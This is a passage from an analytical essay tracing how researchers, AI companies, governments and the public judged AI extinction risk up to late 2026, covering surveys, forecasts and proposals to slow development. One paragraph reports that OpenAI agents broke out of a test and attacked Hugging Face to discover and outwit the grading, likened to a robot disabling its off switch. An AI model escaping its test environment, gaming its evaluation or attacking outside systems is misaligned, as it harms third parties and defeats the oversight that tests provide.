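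Other letters contained stronger demands. In March 2023, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who called for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call, signed by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Russell called this a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. He had written in *Human Compatible* that a ban on AI research would not work. The two positions are compatible, since most AI research does not aim at superintelligence, but he was now asking governments to forbid something he had recently thought unstoppable.

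Prominent researchers reassured the public, and within sixteen years other prominent researchers, mostly different people, were asking for a prohibition. People who disagree with a statement don't usually publicize their refusal to sign it.

### The alarm of 2026

For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who feared an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Then, in late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was graded and to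 outwit it.

This is better evidence for Russell's argument than the invented blackmail scenarios. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's researchers didn't notice at the time. The agents did damage to get a good score, much as the coffee robot disables its off switch to fetch the coffee.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade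 above 10%. Hinton, asked on the BBC about a 10% chance within a decade, said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

These figures are considerably more pessimistic than the survey median of 10%, despite being similar in size, because the survey question had no time limit. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the total risk over fifty years would be about 41%.

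Paul Christiano's warning may be more telling, because he argued in 2022 that people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Proposals to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for the companies to slow down. Sam Altman agreed, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and Russell told NDTV he found that disappointing.

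The companies say that none of them can stop alone. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell notes that Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would stop if everyone else did, which he thinks is unprecedented in the history of capitalism. Kommersant's *Politico* points out that a joint slowdown might also break American competition law, because it could look like collusion. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much the problem is one of coordination and could simply stop.

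Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay doesn't stop Anthropic's smaller experiments or its competitors. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay is useful mainly as an example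 to other companies, or for whatever Anthropic fixes in the meantime.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in November that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, an agent could get much better at breaking into computers without improving at predicting the next word of a novel.

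### How the government and the public responded

The US government's position changed several times during 2026. Gilman writes that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the model's hacking ability, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

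Yet on 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

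The administration has been less friendly to binding rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force, because large companies can pay for auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones. It fits the proposed 60 to 90 day wait much less well, because that rule would most hurt whichever company has the strongest model to help with its research, and in late 2026 Anthropic is at or near the front. But Amodei loses nothing by proposing a rule that Congress may never pass.

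The American public is more worried than its government. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, which The Blaze describes, found that 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Polling began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's call and amid coverage of Coxon's resignation, so some of this worry may not last. "Moderate risk" could also mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. The answers differed surprisingly little by party. Equal shares of Trump voters and Democrats thought destruction was almost certain, though 58% of Democrats favoured a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

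### Russell's two forecasts

Russell also appeared to change his mind in 2026. In February he told the Indian Express that the companies' push for AGI had a 75% chance of failing because of current technical limits. If it did fail, he expected a "mini ice age" in AI research for about a decade (Sinha, *75 per cent chance that current AI development pathways would not lead*). In November he said in Delhi that AGI was one to four years away, as Mint reports.

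The two statements could be closer than they look. Mint paraphrases Russell's November forecast, and the paraphrase may have dropped a condition such as "if the current approach works". If he did come to think that AGI within four years was more likely than not, he moved from odds of one to three to at least even odds. To justify that change, he would need evidence at least three times as likely to appear if the companies are going to succeed as if they are going to fail.

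Russell gave some evidence of that kind when he said that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important open problems in mathematics within days. In February he had expected technical limits to hold, but one of the hardest kinds of reasoning turned out not to be such a limit. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since a computer can check the answers. AI mastering mathematics but still failing at AGI would be less surprising than Russell's new forecast suggests, so a threefold update is defensible but a tenfold one would not be.

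His view of the danger hardly changed. In February, when he expected the companies to fail, he said that overcoming the technical limits would make AI "even more scary".

### Evidence, interest and fashion

Forecasts of AI progress have followed the evidence fairly closely, though slowly. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude solved such a problem after three. Anyone who made that forecast should now expect other abilities sooner too, and forecast dates had already moved earlier by the end of 2024.

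People who expect fast progress in AI don't always expect disaster, so it is hard to say that opinions about catastrophe follow evidence. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, expected AI to succeed reliably at eight-hour software tasks by 2028. AI experts said 2030 and the public said 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Yet in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the existential risk from AI about ten times lower than experts did. The public expects the slowest progress and is also pessimistic about the results. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

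Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. Their median forecast was about right for most of the benchmarks related to AI research, so their fears about AI had not led them to exaggerate what it would soon be able to do. But they overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their good record on benchmarks only weakly supports their views on extinction, which depend on whether people can control AI.

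Self-interest can encourage both reassurance and warnings. In 2009 the researchers who reassured the public also depended on public goodwill and funding, and in 2026 the companies that warn of extinction are also selling AI. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers of an interview series to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But self-interest alone can't explain why academic researchers gave a median of 10% in December 2024. The headlines of September 2026 can't explain it either, because the researchers had answered long before AI Impacts published the result that month.

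Fashion may do more to explain the figure of 10% itself, which now appears in a survey, in interviews and in newspapers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle nine tenths of the human researchers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and that they may give users a false impression of consensus. People can pick up a number in the same way, so a newspaper, a colleague and a chatbot that all give 10% may be repeating the same guess.

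Researchers' views on what to do may be changing faster than their estimates of the risk. In December 2024 AI Impacts found that 34% preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, in what appears to be the same survey. The sample is small and the question was different from the one AI Impacts asked, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. But only 9.7% of the 103 expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity, and almost half expected a good one. Many of those who want to slow down therefore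 seem to be hopeful about success and want more time to prepare for it.
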